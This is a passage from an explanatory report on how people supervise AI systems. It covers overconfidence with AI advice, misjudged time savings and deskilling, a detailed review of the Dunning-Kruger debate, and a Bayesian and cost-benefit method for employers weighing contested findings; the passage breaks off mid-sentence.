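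If AI does make people more confident in their own answers, they may miss fewer of its errors. Among the participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) were mostly overconfident, and they less often gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (a correlation of −0.23). But they also more often rejected its right answers (0.34), and their final accuracy was lower. Ma and colleagues found that people with a higher ECE over-relied on AI more, but their measure of over-reliance also included cases in which the person had been wrong from the start.

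After seeing the AI's advice, participants' confidence in their final answers differed from the AI's average confidence by only about 3 points. Copying the AI's confidence was sensible in this case because about 88% of those final answers agreed with the AI, and the AI was right about as often as its stated confidence implied. If the AI had claimed 95% confidence with the same accuracy, people who copied its confidence would have become badly overconfident.

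### Misjudging what AI saves and what it teaches

People can also be overconfident about how much time an AI system saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, report three studies with 2,691 people on 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. People expected an AI chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average. The measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which wasn't statistically significant. On the easier versions, people took 10 seconds longer with the chatbot, largely because they had to write or paste a prompt.

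Participants were quite accurate about how long they would take alone, predicting 99 seconds when the average was 94. They expected help from another participant to save them only about 11 seconds. The error was specific to AI, and using AI made it worse. After two tasks with the chatbot, people were more inclined to think it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had done the first two tasks alone.

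These results concern speed, and nobody in the studies was checking for errors. They matter for supervision because experience strengthened a mistaken belief instead of correcting it, even though participants had just done the tasks and could have noticed how long they took. A supervisor is much less likely to find out that she missed an error. A manager who believes that AI saves a lot of time may also give supervisors too little time for checking, although Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

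Misjudging one's own skill could do more lasting damage. In an experiment that Koch summarises, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a maths practice aid with 994 school students. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in a later test without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), these students didn't realise they had done worse. A second version of the chatbot, which made students explain their reasoning before it revealed answers, avoided much of the damage.

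Unlike students, many supervisors already have the skills they need when they start using AI. The experiment shows that people can fail to learn a skill without realising it. Losing a skill without noticing may take much longer, so detecting it would require a much longer study.

### Is "metacognitive decoupling" a better description?

People often describe all this as AI amplifying the Dunning-Kruger effect, making the least skilled even more overconfident. Koch argues that this description is too crude and proposes "metacognitive decoupling" instead (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). The quality of people's work is a fair guide to how well they understand it when they work without AI, but a beginner using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. If people judge their ability by their output, they will feel more able when the output improves, even if they understand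 no more than before.

He therefore separates output, understanding, calibration and self-assessed ability, which may change by different amounts. For example, a programmer who approves an agent's code can see that the output is good, but her ability to find its errors depends on her understanding, which may not have improved.

Koch collected no new data and relies mainly on the work of Fernandes and colleagues, who had already suggested that AI might decouple people's performance from their judgement of it. In their statistical model, weak performers' extra overestimation, present without AI, disappeared when people used ChatGPT. If AI amplified the Dunning-Kruger effect, that extra overestimation would have grown. The raw scores are less clear. Among ChatGPT users in the first study, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by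 1.7, so the claim that the pattern disappeared depends on the model's corrections for noise and for the 20-point limit.

The data also contradict part of the theory. In the second study, the gap between estimated and actual scores stayed the same with AI, although Koch's diagram of the findings shows it widening. After answering 20 questions with ChatGPT, people in the first study raised their estimates of the joint score, which really was higher, but not their estimates of what they could do alone.

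The theory can accommodate this because it allows calibration either to worsen or merely to fail to improve. It also predicts that the result will vary with how people form their confidence. It is therefore hard to refute unless researchers measure all four quantities in the same people. Fernandes and colleagues didn't test participants' understanding without AI afterwards, so their studies can't show whether output and understanding diverged.

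Koch also cites a survey in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more, which complicates the idea that confidence is the problem. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure how many errors the workers caught, but the pattern matches what Lee and Moray found among operators of a simulated plant.

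"Decoupling" describes the logic-test results better than "amplified Dunning-Kruger effect" does, mainly because it doesn't imply that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most. But neither term describes people's confidence in their ability to catch an AI system's errors. Researchers could test whether working with AI changes that confidence by measuring it before and after supervisors spend several weeks with a system.

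## Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that people who are bad at something often don't realise it, because spotting a mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write faulty sentences and fail to see what is wrong with them. This is the Dunning-Kruger effect, which He and colleagues used to explain why some people misuse AI advice. Other researchers have reproduced the original pattern many times, but they dispute whether a lack of skill causes it or whether it comes from vague guesses, general optimism and the way researchers sort people into groups.

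### The original studies

Kruger and Dunning (1999) reported four studies of Cornell University students in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The students also ranked their own ability to recognise what is funny, on a percentile scale where 50 is average. On average, the quarter of students whose ratings least matched the comedians' were at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 58th.

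A sense of humour is partly a matter of taste, so the other studies used questions with definite answers.

| Test | Group | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (45 students, 20 questions) | Lowest quarter | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Highest quarter | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (84 students, 20 questions) | Lowest quarter | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
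| | Highest quarter | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card problems (140 students, 10 problems) | Lowest quarter | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Highest quarter | 90 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

The lowest scorers overestimated both their rank and the number of questions they got right. The highest scorers underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning thought this was because people who found the test easy assumed that everyone else had too.

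To check this, they invited back the lowest- and highest-scoring quarters of the grammar study a few weeks later and had each student mark five classmates' tests. The low scorers' marks had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the high scorers' marks. After seeing their classmates' work, the high scorers raised their estimates of their own rank, but the low scorers didn't lower theirs.

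The last study tested whether becoming more skilled helps people judge their own performance. Each problem showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". Students had to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The right answer is A and 4, because an even number on the back of the A or a vowel on the back of the 4 would break the rule. Many people are tempted to turn over the 7, but nothing on its back could break the rule.

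After the test, half of the students had a short lesson in solving such problems, while the others did an unrelated task. All of them then reviewed their own answers. In the lowest-scoring quarter, students' average estimate of their score fell from 5.3 to 1.0 among the 19 who had the lesson and rose from 5.8 to 6.3 among the 18 who didn't.

This is good evidence that teaching people a skill can help them see their past mistakes. It is weaker evidence about low scorers in general, because these students had solved almost none of the problems. They had probably applied the same wrong rule repeatedly, whereas low scorers on most tests get some answers right and are unsure about many of their answers.

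Kruger and Dunning also argued that poor *metacognitive skill* explained the low scorers' overestimates. They measured it by counting how many of the ten answers each student correctly marked as right or wrong. But for a student who got everything wrong, this count contains the same information as the overestimate. If she thinks she solved six problems but solved none, she has wrongly marked six answers as right and overestimated her score by six. A strong relationship between the two measures was almost inevitable in this group.

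### The same pattern from vague guesses

Suppose that people have no idea how they rank and that their guesses average the 50th percentile, whatever their skill. The lowest quarter of scorers, whose average percentile is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by an average of 37.5 points, and the highest quarter, whose average is 87.5, would underestimate themselves by the same amount. These opposite errors would appear even though everyone had equally little insight into their own rank.

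Kruger and Dunning had anticipated this objection. They replied that it predicts errors of equal size at both ends, whereas their lowest quarter was nearly four times as far off as their highest. But the errors become unequal if people also tend to think they are better than average. Suppose that guesses have a correlation of 0.3 with actual rank, vary as widely as the ranks do and are 15 points too high on average. Then

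estimated percentile = 65 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

The lowest quarter put themselves at 65 − 11.25 = 53.75, an overestimate of 41.25 points. The highest quarter put themselves at 65 + 11.25 = 76.25, an underestimate of 11.25 points. The lowest quarter's error is 3.7 times as large as the highest quarter's, although the same formula applies to everyone.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, made this argument three years after the original paper. (Krueger and Kruger are different people.) They repeated the experiment and found that the errors at the two ends were no longer lopsided once they removed either the general optimism or *regression to the mean*. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people who are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on any other measure imperfectly related to it. Krueger and Mueller also tested several candidates for the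 missing skill and found no evidence that any explained the errors.

*The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) illustrates regression with height and weight. The shortest 25 people in a group of 100 will not all be the lightest 25, so on average they will rank higher for weight than for height. The loose connection between height and weight is enough to explain this, and researchers need not look for another reason why short people are "relatively overweight". The pattern would appear even with perfect measurements.

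The results of Kruger and Dunning's logic test fit this account well. On average, the students placed themselves at the 61st percentile. If every student had given that estimate, the lowest quarter would have overestimated by 49 points and the highest quarter would have underestimated by 25. The actual errors were 50 and 18 points. The lowest and highest scorers also gave almost identical estimates of how many questions they had got right, so the high scorers showed little sign of superior insight on that measure.

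This general optimism can reverse, however. Katherine Burson and colleagues (2006) pointed out that people tend to rank themselves below average on tasks that feel hard, as Moore and Healy's explanation of overplacement also predicts. If guesses are 15 points too low instead of too high, the pattern in the example above reverses, and the lowest quarter overestimate by only 11.25 points while the highest quarter underestimate by 41.25. Burson's team found such a reversal when they made quiz questions harder by requiring very precise answers. The best performers made larger errors than the worst performers, which made them seem to be the ones who lacked insight.

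Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), including both Kruger and Dunning, defended the original theory in *Why the unskilled are unaware*. They objected that the original tests had not been easy, since students had on average solved only half of the card problems and about two thirds of the grammar questions. Burson's team had also deliberately chosen extreme and unfamiliar tasks, so their results show that the pattern can reverse, not that it usually does. That is a reasonable point about familiar tasks like exams. But a theory in which low skill itself produces the larger error still has to explain why more skilled people make the larger error when the questions change.

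Other critics have reproduced the pattern without any psychology. Edward Nuhfer and colleagues produced a similar graph from random numbers. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, added limits on scores, so that someone who scores zero can misjudge it only by overestimating. Their statistical model fits the data almost perfectly. The graph therefore can't establish a special deficit among the unskilled, but the fit doesn't rule one out, because a model with a small deficit might fit just as well.

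### Taking luck out of the test

Some of the regression comes from bad luck on the test. In Juslin and colleagues' example, people who scored low by chance looked overconfident even though nobody was biased.

The problem arises because researchers use the same score both to decide who is unskilled and to measure how far those people overestimated. McIntosh and Della Sala call this double-dipping, and a study of people using AI by He and colleagues did it too. Researchers can avoid it by sorting people on one half of a test and measuring their overestimation on the other half.

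Ehrlinger and colleagues used a second test to estimate how much luck mattered. They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their rank and score immediately after a real exam. Students in the lowest quarter were at the 15th percentile and thought they were at the 61st. Five weeks later the class sat another exam, and ranks on the two exams had a correlation of 0.52. Ehrlinger and colleagues treated this figure as the reliability of the first exam and made the standard correction:

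corrected slope = observed slope / reliability

Here the slope is how many points students' estimates rise for each extra point of actual rank. The correction reduced a 49-point overestimate by only about 5 points, so bad luck on the exam explained little of the error.

This didn't rule out the noise account, though. Estimates rose only from 61 in the lowest quarter to 73 in the highest, a slope of about 0.17. Dividing that by 0.52 gives about 0.32, close to the 0.3 in the example above. The students also ranked themselves nearly 20 points too high on average. The correction removes noise from the exam scores but not the students' vague estimates and general optimism, which are enough to produce a large overestimate at the bottom.

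Jan Feld and colleagues (2017) grouped economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared the students' estimates with their scores on a new exam. This avoided using the same score both to group students and to measure how much they overestimated themselves. The Dunning-Kruger pattern was weaker but still present, so luck on the new exam can't be the whole explanation. However, the study can't show whether the weaker students had less insight into their own performance or were just as imprecise and optimistic as everyone else.

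McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tried to separate these possibilities by measuring insight directly. A journal approved their methods before they collected any data, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The 151 participants, all university students or graduates, solved puzzles by choosing which of two pieces completed a grid of shapes. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On the next 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (very uncertain) to 4 (very certain). At the end, they estimated their score and their rank.

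As usual, less skilled participants overestimated themselves more. Skill on the first set correlated with overestimation on the second, at −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. Because the researchers had measured skill separately, luck on the second set could not have produced these results.

They then used signal detection theory to analyse the confidence ratings. Sensitivity, or d′, measured how well people told the right piece from the wrong one. *Meta-d′* measured, in the same units, how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Poor performers had a lower meta-d′, so they were worse at knowing which of their answers were wrong, as you would expect of people with less information to go on. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which shows how well people use the information they have, had no significant relationship with performance.

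Poor performers were also less confident than good performers. McIntosh and colleagues estimated how much performance scores, insight and confidence each contributed to the link between low skill and overestimation of rank. Nearly all of the link came from the scores, which necessarily enter the calculation when researchers subtract a person's actual rank from her estimate. Differences in insight and confidence slightly weakened the link.

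The weakest participants barely beat guessing, yet their average confidence was about 2.3 out of 4. Nobody can say for certain whether this was too high, because a rating of 2.3 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of being right. McIntosh and colleagues argue that it was appropriate, because the best participants gave similar ratings to the answers they got wrong. A scale from 50% to 100% would have settled the question.

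An earlier experiment from the same group is easier to interpret. People pointed at dots that flashed on a touchscreen and then estimated how many they had hit. Those with poor aim overestimated more. The researchers then gave them bigger dots and the accurate people smaller ones, so that everybody hit about half. People with poor aim were still worse at judging which attempts had succeeded, but they no longer overestimated their success more than anyone else. Their poorer judgment of individual attempts therefore had not caused their greater overestimation, at least for pointing at dots.

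### Does self-knowledge improve with skill?

*The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) proposed two tests that don't compare quarters of the sample. Both begin by fitting a line that predicts people's self-ratings from their measured ability.

If unskilled people know less about themselves, their self-ratings should be more scattered around the line than those of skilled people. The researchers checked this with the Glejser test, which measures the correlation between ability and distance from the line. The line should also bend, because self-ratings would hardly rise with ability among people with little insight but would rise steeply among people with a lot of it. The noise account predicts a straight line with the same scatter throughout, as in the formula above.

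Gignac and Zajenkowski measured the intelligence of 929 people and asked them to rate it on a 25-point scale. A straight line described the relationship between measured and self-rated intelligence well, and the size of people's deviations from that line was almost uncorrelated with their measured intelligence (r = −0.05).

Scatter alone would be a poor test, because people can all be wrong in the same way. If every unskilled person claimed to be slightly above average, their ratings would hardly scatter, even though they reflected no self-knowledge. But the line would be flat at the low end, so the two tests together are more convincing than either alone.

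In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objected to how the two researchers had converted self-ratings into IQ scores. They had spaced the scale's 25 boxes evenly, from an IQ of 40 for the lowest to 160 for the highest. A person who ticked box 23 got a self-rated IQ of 150, which fewer than 1 person in 1,000 reaches. Hiller thought this person more likely meant that they were in the top tenth, which starts at an IQ of about 119. If their measured IQ was 115.5, the even spacing turned an error of 3.5 points into one of 34.5.

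Towards the low end, the even spacing has the opposite effect. Someone who ticked box 10 got a self-rated IQ of 85, but Hiller took that tick to mean around the 40th percentile, or an IQ of about 96. If that person's measured IQ was 84.5, they had overestimated it by 11.5 points on Hiller's reading, but the even spacing recorded an error of only half a point. The scoring could therefore have hidden the difference that Gignac and Zajenkowski were looking for. Hiller admitted that he hadn't tested what people meant by their ticks.

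He had a similar worry about a replication by Curtis Dunkel and colleagues (2023). They had asked people to rate their own intelligence on two questions, one with six possible answers and the other with four, and then converted the combined answers into IQ scores. Nobody knows whether the step from "slightly above average" to "moderately above average" is as big as the step below it, and the spacing a researcher chooses can affect whether a line bends. Dunkel told Hiller that leaving the answers unconverted would probably have been the easiest and most valid approach.

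Gignac and Zajenkowski responded in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) by reanalysing their data with the spacing that Hiller recommended, and they still found no evidence for the effect. They also found one earlier study that had asked people to rate their intelligence in percentiles, as Hiller preferred, and its data largely failed to support the effect too. The reanalysis answers the specific objection about their data fairly well.

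*Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion using the same methods on data from a study that followed a nationally representative group of British children. It combined the children's scores on 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and compared them with the children's own ratings, at 10 and 16, of how clever and how good at school they were. Self-ratings tracked ability more closely among more able people. Men tended to overrate themselves and women to underrate themselves, but the effect did not differ by gender.

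Eighteen tests leave less room for luck than one, and a national sample should include far more people of low ability than a group of Cornell students does. But children's opinions of their own intelligence don't come in evenly spaced units either, so Hiller's concern applies here too. Adults judging their performance on a particular task may also behave differently from children judging their general ability.

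Adamecz and colleagues, like Gignac and Zajenkowski, tested whether able people know themselves better. This is slightly different from the question behind the original graph, which is whether unskilled people overestimate themselves more. The two questions can have different answers. In the dot experiment, once everyone hit equally often, people with poor aim still had less insight but no longer overestimated themselves more than others did.

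### A reasonable person can overestimate herself

Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) treated self-assessment as rational inference. In their model, a person starts with a belief about how good she is and updates it as she works through a test, using hints such as whether an answer feels right. If she can't tell her good answers from her bad ones, she learns little from the hints and her belief should change little.

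As a simplified example, suppose that everyone starts out believing she is at the 70th percentile. This could be reasonable for a student at a selective university, who may have been near the top of every class until then. She then gives 70% of the weight in her final estimate to this belief and 30% to the hints, which are right on average. The lowest quarter will put themselves at 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 12.5 = 52.75, about 40 points too high. The highest quarter will put themselves at 75.25, about 12 points too low.

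Suppose the lowest scorers get poorer hints and sensibly give them only half as much weight. Their estimate rises to 0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 12.5 = 61.4, which is 49 points too high. Their lack of insight adds about 9 points to an overestimate that would have been 40 points anyway. So a lack of skill can make self-assessment worse and still account for only a small part of the pattern.

Jansen's team tested models of this kind on logic and grammar quiz data from two studies, each with more than 3,500 people. *The Dunning-Kruger effect revisited* (Mazor and Fleming, 2021) describes the work as combining computational modelling with a large-scale replication of the original findings. The model that best fitted the data assumed that poor performers were worse at judging whether their answers were right.

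Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, takes this result as confirmation of the original theory. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, reply that the extra assumption improved the fit only slightly. It mattered only for people at the extremes of ability, and when Jansen's team plotted the results by quarters, as in the original paper, the models with and without it looked the same. Both descriptions can be correct, because researchers with thousands of participants can detect a difference in insight that is too small to explain much of the overestimation.

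### Dunning's defence

Dunning, responding to McIntosh and Della Sala's first article, complained that they had ignored evidence against their view. He cited Feld's study, the corrections for unreliable tests and the work by Jansen's team. He also criticised Nuhfer's largest study, in which more than a thousand people, from new undergraduates to professors, assessed their own scientific skills in detail. Nuhfer's team had found that large errors were rare and were as often underestimates as overestimates. Dunning argued that the team had lost much of the detail by sorting people into crude categories, such as those more or less than 20 points overconfident.

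Eric Gaze, a member of Nuhfer's team, later wrote in Scientific American that nearly 80% of unskilled students in the team's data had estimated their ability fairly well, while 3.9% had significantly underestimated it. That leaves about 16% who overestimated it badly. How worrying that is depends on the job and on how wide a margin counts as "fairly well", which is why Dunning's point about categories matters.

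Dunning's most interesting evidence concerns people with systematic misconceptions. In work with Elanor Williams and Justin Kruger, he asked people questions such as how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265. Some people think the money grows by £5 every year, so they answer £200 and are quite sure of it. People with no theory are more likely to realise that they don't know. Dunning reports that the effect is strongest among people with such misconceptions, and he argues that this would make no sense if the effect were only statistical.

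The card problems probably belong in this category, and so does the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a study of that test, found that giving the intuitive wrong answers predicted overconfidence. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that wrong rules can cause genuine overconfidence, but regard these as special cases. Neither side has counted how common such tasks are outside the laboratory, so we don't know whether these cases are unusual.

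McIntosh and Della Sala are less impressed by Dunning's examples from public opinion. In one survey, about a third of 1,300 Americans claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism, and this group knew the least. The group also endorsed many myths about autism. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that if the knowledge test included some of those myths, the researchers had measured the same thing twice.

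Part of the disagreement is over what the term "Dunning-Kruger effect" means. Dunning writes that the effect is real because low scorers misjudge themselves "regardless of what may be producing it", but elsewhere in the same article he uses the name for his explanation of why they do so. McIntosh and Della Sala use it only for the pattern of misjudgment, which they agree is strong. In March 2026, Koch still described both the interpretation and the measurement of the effect as debated.

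### Three claims that share one name

The claim that *low scorers overestimate themselves* has plenty of support. In a study that Dunning cites, 36 of 95 medical students failed a test of resuscitation skills. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed before watching a video of their performance, and 17 realised it afterwards. Low scorers also overestimated themselves in Ehrlinger and colleagues' other experiments, including ones that rewarded accurate estimates, so they probably believed their estimates.

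The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021), that even if regression produces the whole pattern, people with low ability are still overestimating how well they will do. The exception is any part of the pattern that comes from luck on the test. A student who knows her subject but has a bad day overestimates her score without overestimating her ability.

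On many ordinary tests, though not all, low scorers overestimate themselves more than other people misjudge themselves. Among more than 1,100 medical students on one course, those who got a D+ or lower expected a B− on average, at least four steps too high, while those who got an A expected a B+, two steps too low. This difference depends heavily on how optimistic people are overall, and it can disappear or reverse when the questions feel hard. On the puzzles that McIntosh and colleagues used, the best performers underestimated their scores by more than the worst performers overestimated theirs.

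The evidence is weakest for the claim that *lack of skill causes the extra overestimation*. People who know less are usually worse at telling which of their answers are wrong, and the card lesson helped them see their errors. But the dot experiment and the puzzle study found that this difference didn't produce the larger overestimates, and the models that Jansen's team compared suggest it produced only a small part of them. The resuscitation test isn't evidence either way, because Dunning doesn't report how many of the students who passed thought they had passed. If nearly everyone expected to pass, the students who failed would seem worse at judging their own performance even if they were as good at it as the rest.

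Misconceptions support the original theory best. Someone who confidently applies a wrong rule lacks the knowledge that would reveal the error, and learning the right rule can correct both the answer and the confidence. For people who are merely unsure, a low score is poor evidence that they think they are experts. In the puzzle study, low scorers were less confident than high scorers.

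## How much weight should a contested finding carry?

An employer who needs people to check an AI system has to choose reviewers, train them and decide whose work gets a second look, even though psychologists haven't settled the Dunning-Kruger dispute. She can still use disputed research in four steps. She works out which of her decisions depend on the disputed claim, then how strongly the evidence supports it, then whether the result would hold in her workplace. Last, she weighs the harm of acting on a false finding against the effort of running a local test.

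### Step one: which decisions depend on the dispute?

In *Can 'regression to the mean' explain the 'Dunning-Kruger effect'?* (2021), Andrew Gelman suggests asking what is really going on with the Dunning-Kruger effect instead of whether it is real, because effects like this are large in some settings, small in others and sometimes reversed. An employer can also ask what she would do differently under each explanation of the effect.

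| Decision | If lack of skill causes the overestimates | If vague guesses and general optimism cause them |
|---|---|---|
| How to choose reviewers | By measured performance | By measured performance |
| Whose self-ratings to distrust | Mainly the weakest reviewers' | Everyone's |
| What to expect from skill training | Fewer misses and more accurate self-ratings | Fewer misses, but self-ratings may stay as vague as before |

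Choosing reviewers by measured performance is sound under either explanation, because self-ratings are a poor guide in both cases. In the exam study by Ehrlinger and colleagues, the weakest and strongest students ranked themselves so similarly that a manager hiring by self-ratings would struggle to tell the two groups apart.

A manager who accepts Kruger and Dunning's explanation might train her reviewers and then let them decide which of their own cases need a second look. If the explanation is wrong, they may get better at finding errors but not at knowing which ones they missed, and the second looks will go to the wrong cases.

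### Step two: how far should a study change your mind?

Take the claim that skill training also gives reviewers better knowledge of their own mistakes. Bayes' rule shows how much a new result should change the odds that it is true:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose the manager starts with even odds, 1 to 1, and then reads a study whose result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. Then another team repeats the study and finds no effect, a result half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds fall to 3 × ½ = 1.5 to 1, or 60%, so she should still think the claim is slightly more likely to be true than false.

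The ratio is also called a Bayes factor. Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, treat a factor of 3 as weak evidence, since it leaves someone who began with even odds a one-in-four chance of being wrong. They count evidence as strong from a factor of 10, which would make the same person 91% confident in the claim. A sceptic who began at 10 to 1 against the claim would be only 23% confident after a study with a factor of 3.

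A failed replication counts for more if the replication was larger. A ratio of one half is about right for a replication that had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect. If it had a 90% chance, failure would be about a tenth as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (10% against 95%, with the usual significance threshold). The manager's 75% would then fall to 24%.

The ratio also depends on which rival explanation the claim is compared with. General optimism combined with vague guesses predicts much the same Dunning-Kruger graph as a lack of skill does, so the ratio between those two explanations is close to 1, and replicating the graph another hundred times would barely change the odds. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, point out more generally that an original study and its replication can share a flaw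 and produce the same misleading result.

Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and of researchers to shelve the rest, weakens these ratios. Suppose a study has a 60% chance of a positive result if an effect is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. One positive study then has a ratio of 12. But suppose the researchers had five independent tries and would have published any positive one. The chance of at least one positive result is then 99% if the effect is real and 23% if it isn't, so the ratio is only 4.4. With 20 tries it is 1.6, which raises a 50% probability that the effect is real to only 61%. A reader usually can't tell how many tries there were, so it makes sense to give more weight to studies whose methods and analysis the researchers fixed in advance.

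The bias in psychology seems to have been large. Etz and Vandekerckhove examined 72 published studies and found strong evidence for an effect in 43% of them at face value, but in only 26% after correcting for publication bias. In *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, Ingre and Nilsonne (2018) used the share of findings that replicated to estimate that 41% to 62% of the published positive findings were true, and that researchers had obtained 55 to 98 negative results for each one published. These estimates depend on assumptions about how often psychologists test true hypotheses.

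Even findings that replicate tend to shrink. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) describes repeats of 100 psychology studies. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20, and the share of statistically significant results fell from 97% to 36%. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 164 papers from across the social sciences, and 49% replicated by the usual standard. Among the psychology papers, the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11. Some shrinkage was inevitable because they had selected only positive findings, but most findings that reach an employer have been selected in the same way.

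So a manager who reads about a new effect should probably halve its reported size before making plans. Ma and colleagues' correlation of 0.34 between poorly calibrated self-confidence and over-reliance on AI would become 0.17, and account for about 3% of the variation in over-reliance between people instead of 12%. The replication projects mostly covered older studies on other subjects, so halving is a rough starting point.

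### Step three: would it hold for trained staff on long tasks?

A finding can hold for people in an experiment but not for people in an office. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a case in which one team of researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
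|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people made the AI's answers worse, so the bird results alone would give too favorable a picture of how well people and AI work together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

They found the same pattern across 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). This loss was 0.27 on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. On tasks where people create something, there was a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 results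 it could have been chance. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their results alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, adding people worsened its results by 0.54.

Approving or rejecting an AI's output is a decision task, and many supervisors now check systems that outperform them, so those supervisors are in the group with the worst results. But these experiments measured overall performance, which is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors people caught.

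The same researchers have since published a much larger synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. The main pattern held, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever of the two did better alone.

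The two analyses differ in the details. In the 2024 one, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers, whether people and AI divided up the work, or what kind of people took part. In the new one, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers and when the work was divided to some extent, and crowd workers gained less than other participants. The new comparisons are exploratory, and smaller experiments showed larger gains, which can be a sign of publication bias. An employer should rely more on the broad pattern than on any design tip from either analysis.

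Other research also suggests that the task matters a great deal. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compared how much psychology and economics results vary when researchers change the participants and when they change the design of the experiment. The typical standard deviation of the true effect was 0.06 across groups of participants and 0.23 across designs. If the average effect is 0.2 and the true effects follow a bell curve, changing the participants would almost never reverse the effect, but about one in five equally reasonable designs would. The figure for designs comes from only two papers, neither about checking AI.

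Experiments on AI supervision differ from real workplaces in their participants and their AI systems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system.

Trained staff may well make different mistakes from crowd workers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a study of 95 people who judged tutors' praise of students with help from GPT-4 models. People with no tutoring experience tended to follow the AI and became more accurate, while experienced tutors often overrode it when it was right. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, more experienced participants also relied less on the AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals,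 found that experts more often reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied it or checked it only superficially. So a miss rate measured on crowd workers may be too high for experts, and the false-alarm rate too low.

Long sessions could push the miss rate back up. Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, and an experiment with 20 questions would end before such a decline appeared. No general correction can convert a crowd worker's miss rate into a radiologist's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as information about one combination of people, task and AI system, and employers can conclude little more than that from most of these results.

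### Step four: act, test or wait?

Return to the manager who wants trained reviewers to choose which of their cases get a second look. Suppose that, after thinking about how her workplace differs from the experiments, she still gives the plan a 60% chance of working. If it works, it saves $50,000 a year in reviewers' time. If it doesn't, the extra missed errors cost $100,000. Acting now has an expected value of

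0.6 × $50,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 = −$10,000

so on these numbers she shouldn't do it. But suppose that for $10,000 she could plant known errors in her reviewers' work and find out for certain whether the plan works. She would go ahead only if it did, for an expected first-year gain of 0.6 × $50,000 − $10,000 = $20,000. A less reliable test, which approves the plan 80% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, would still leave her $10,000 ahead.

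In general, a perfect test is worth its price if it costs less than both

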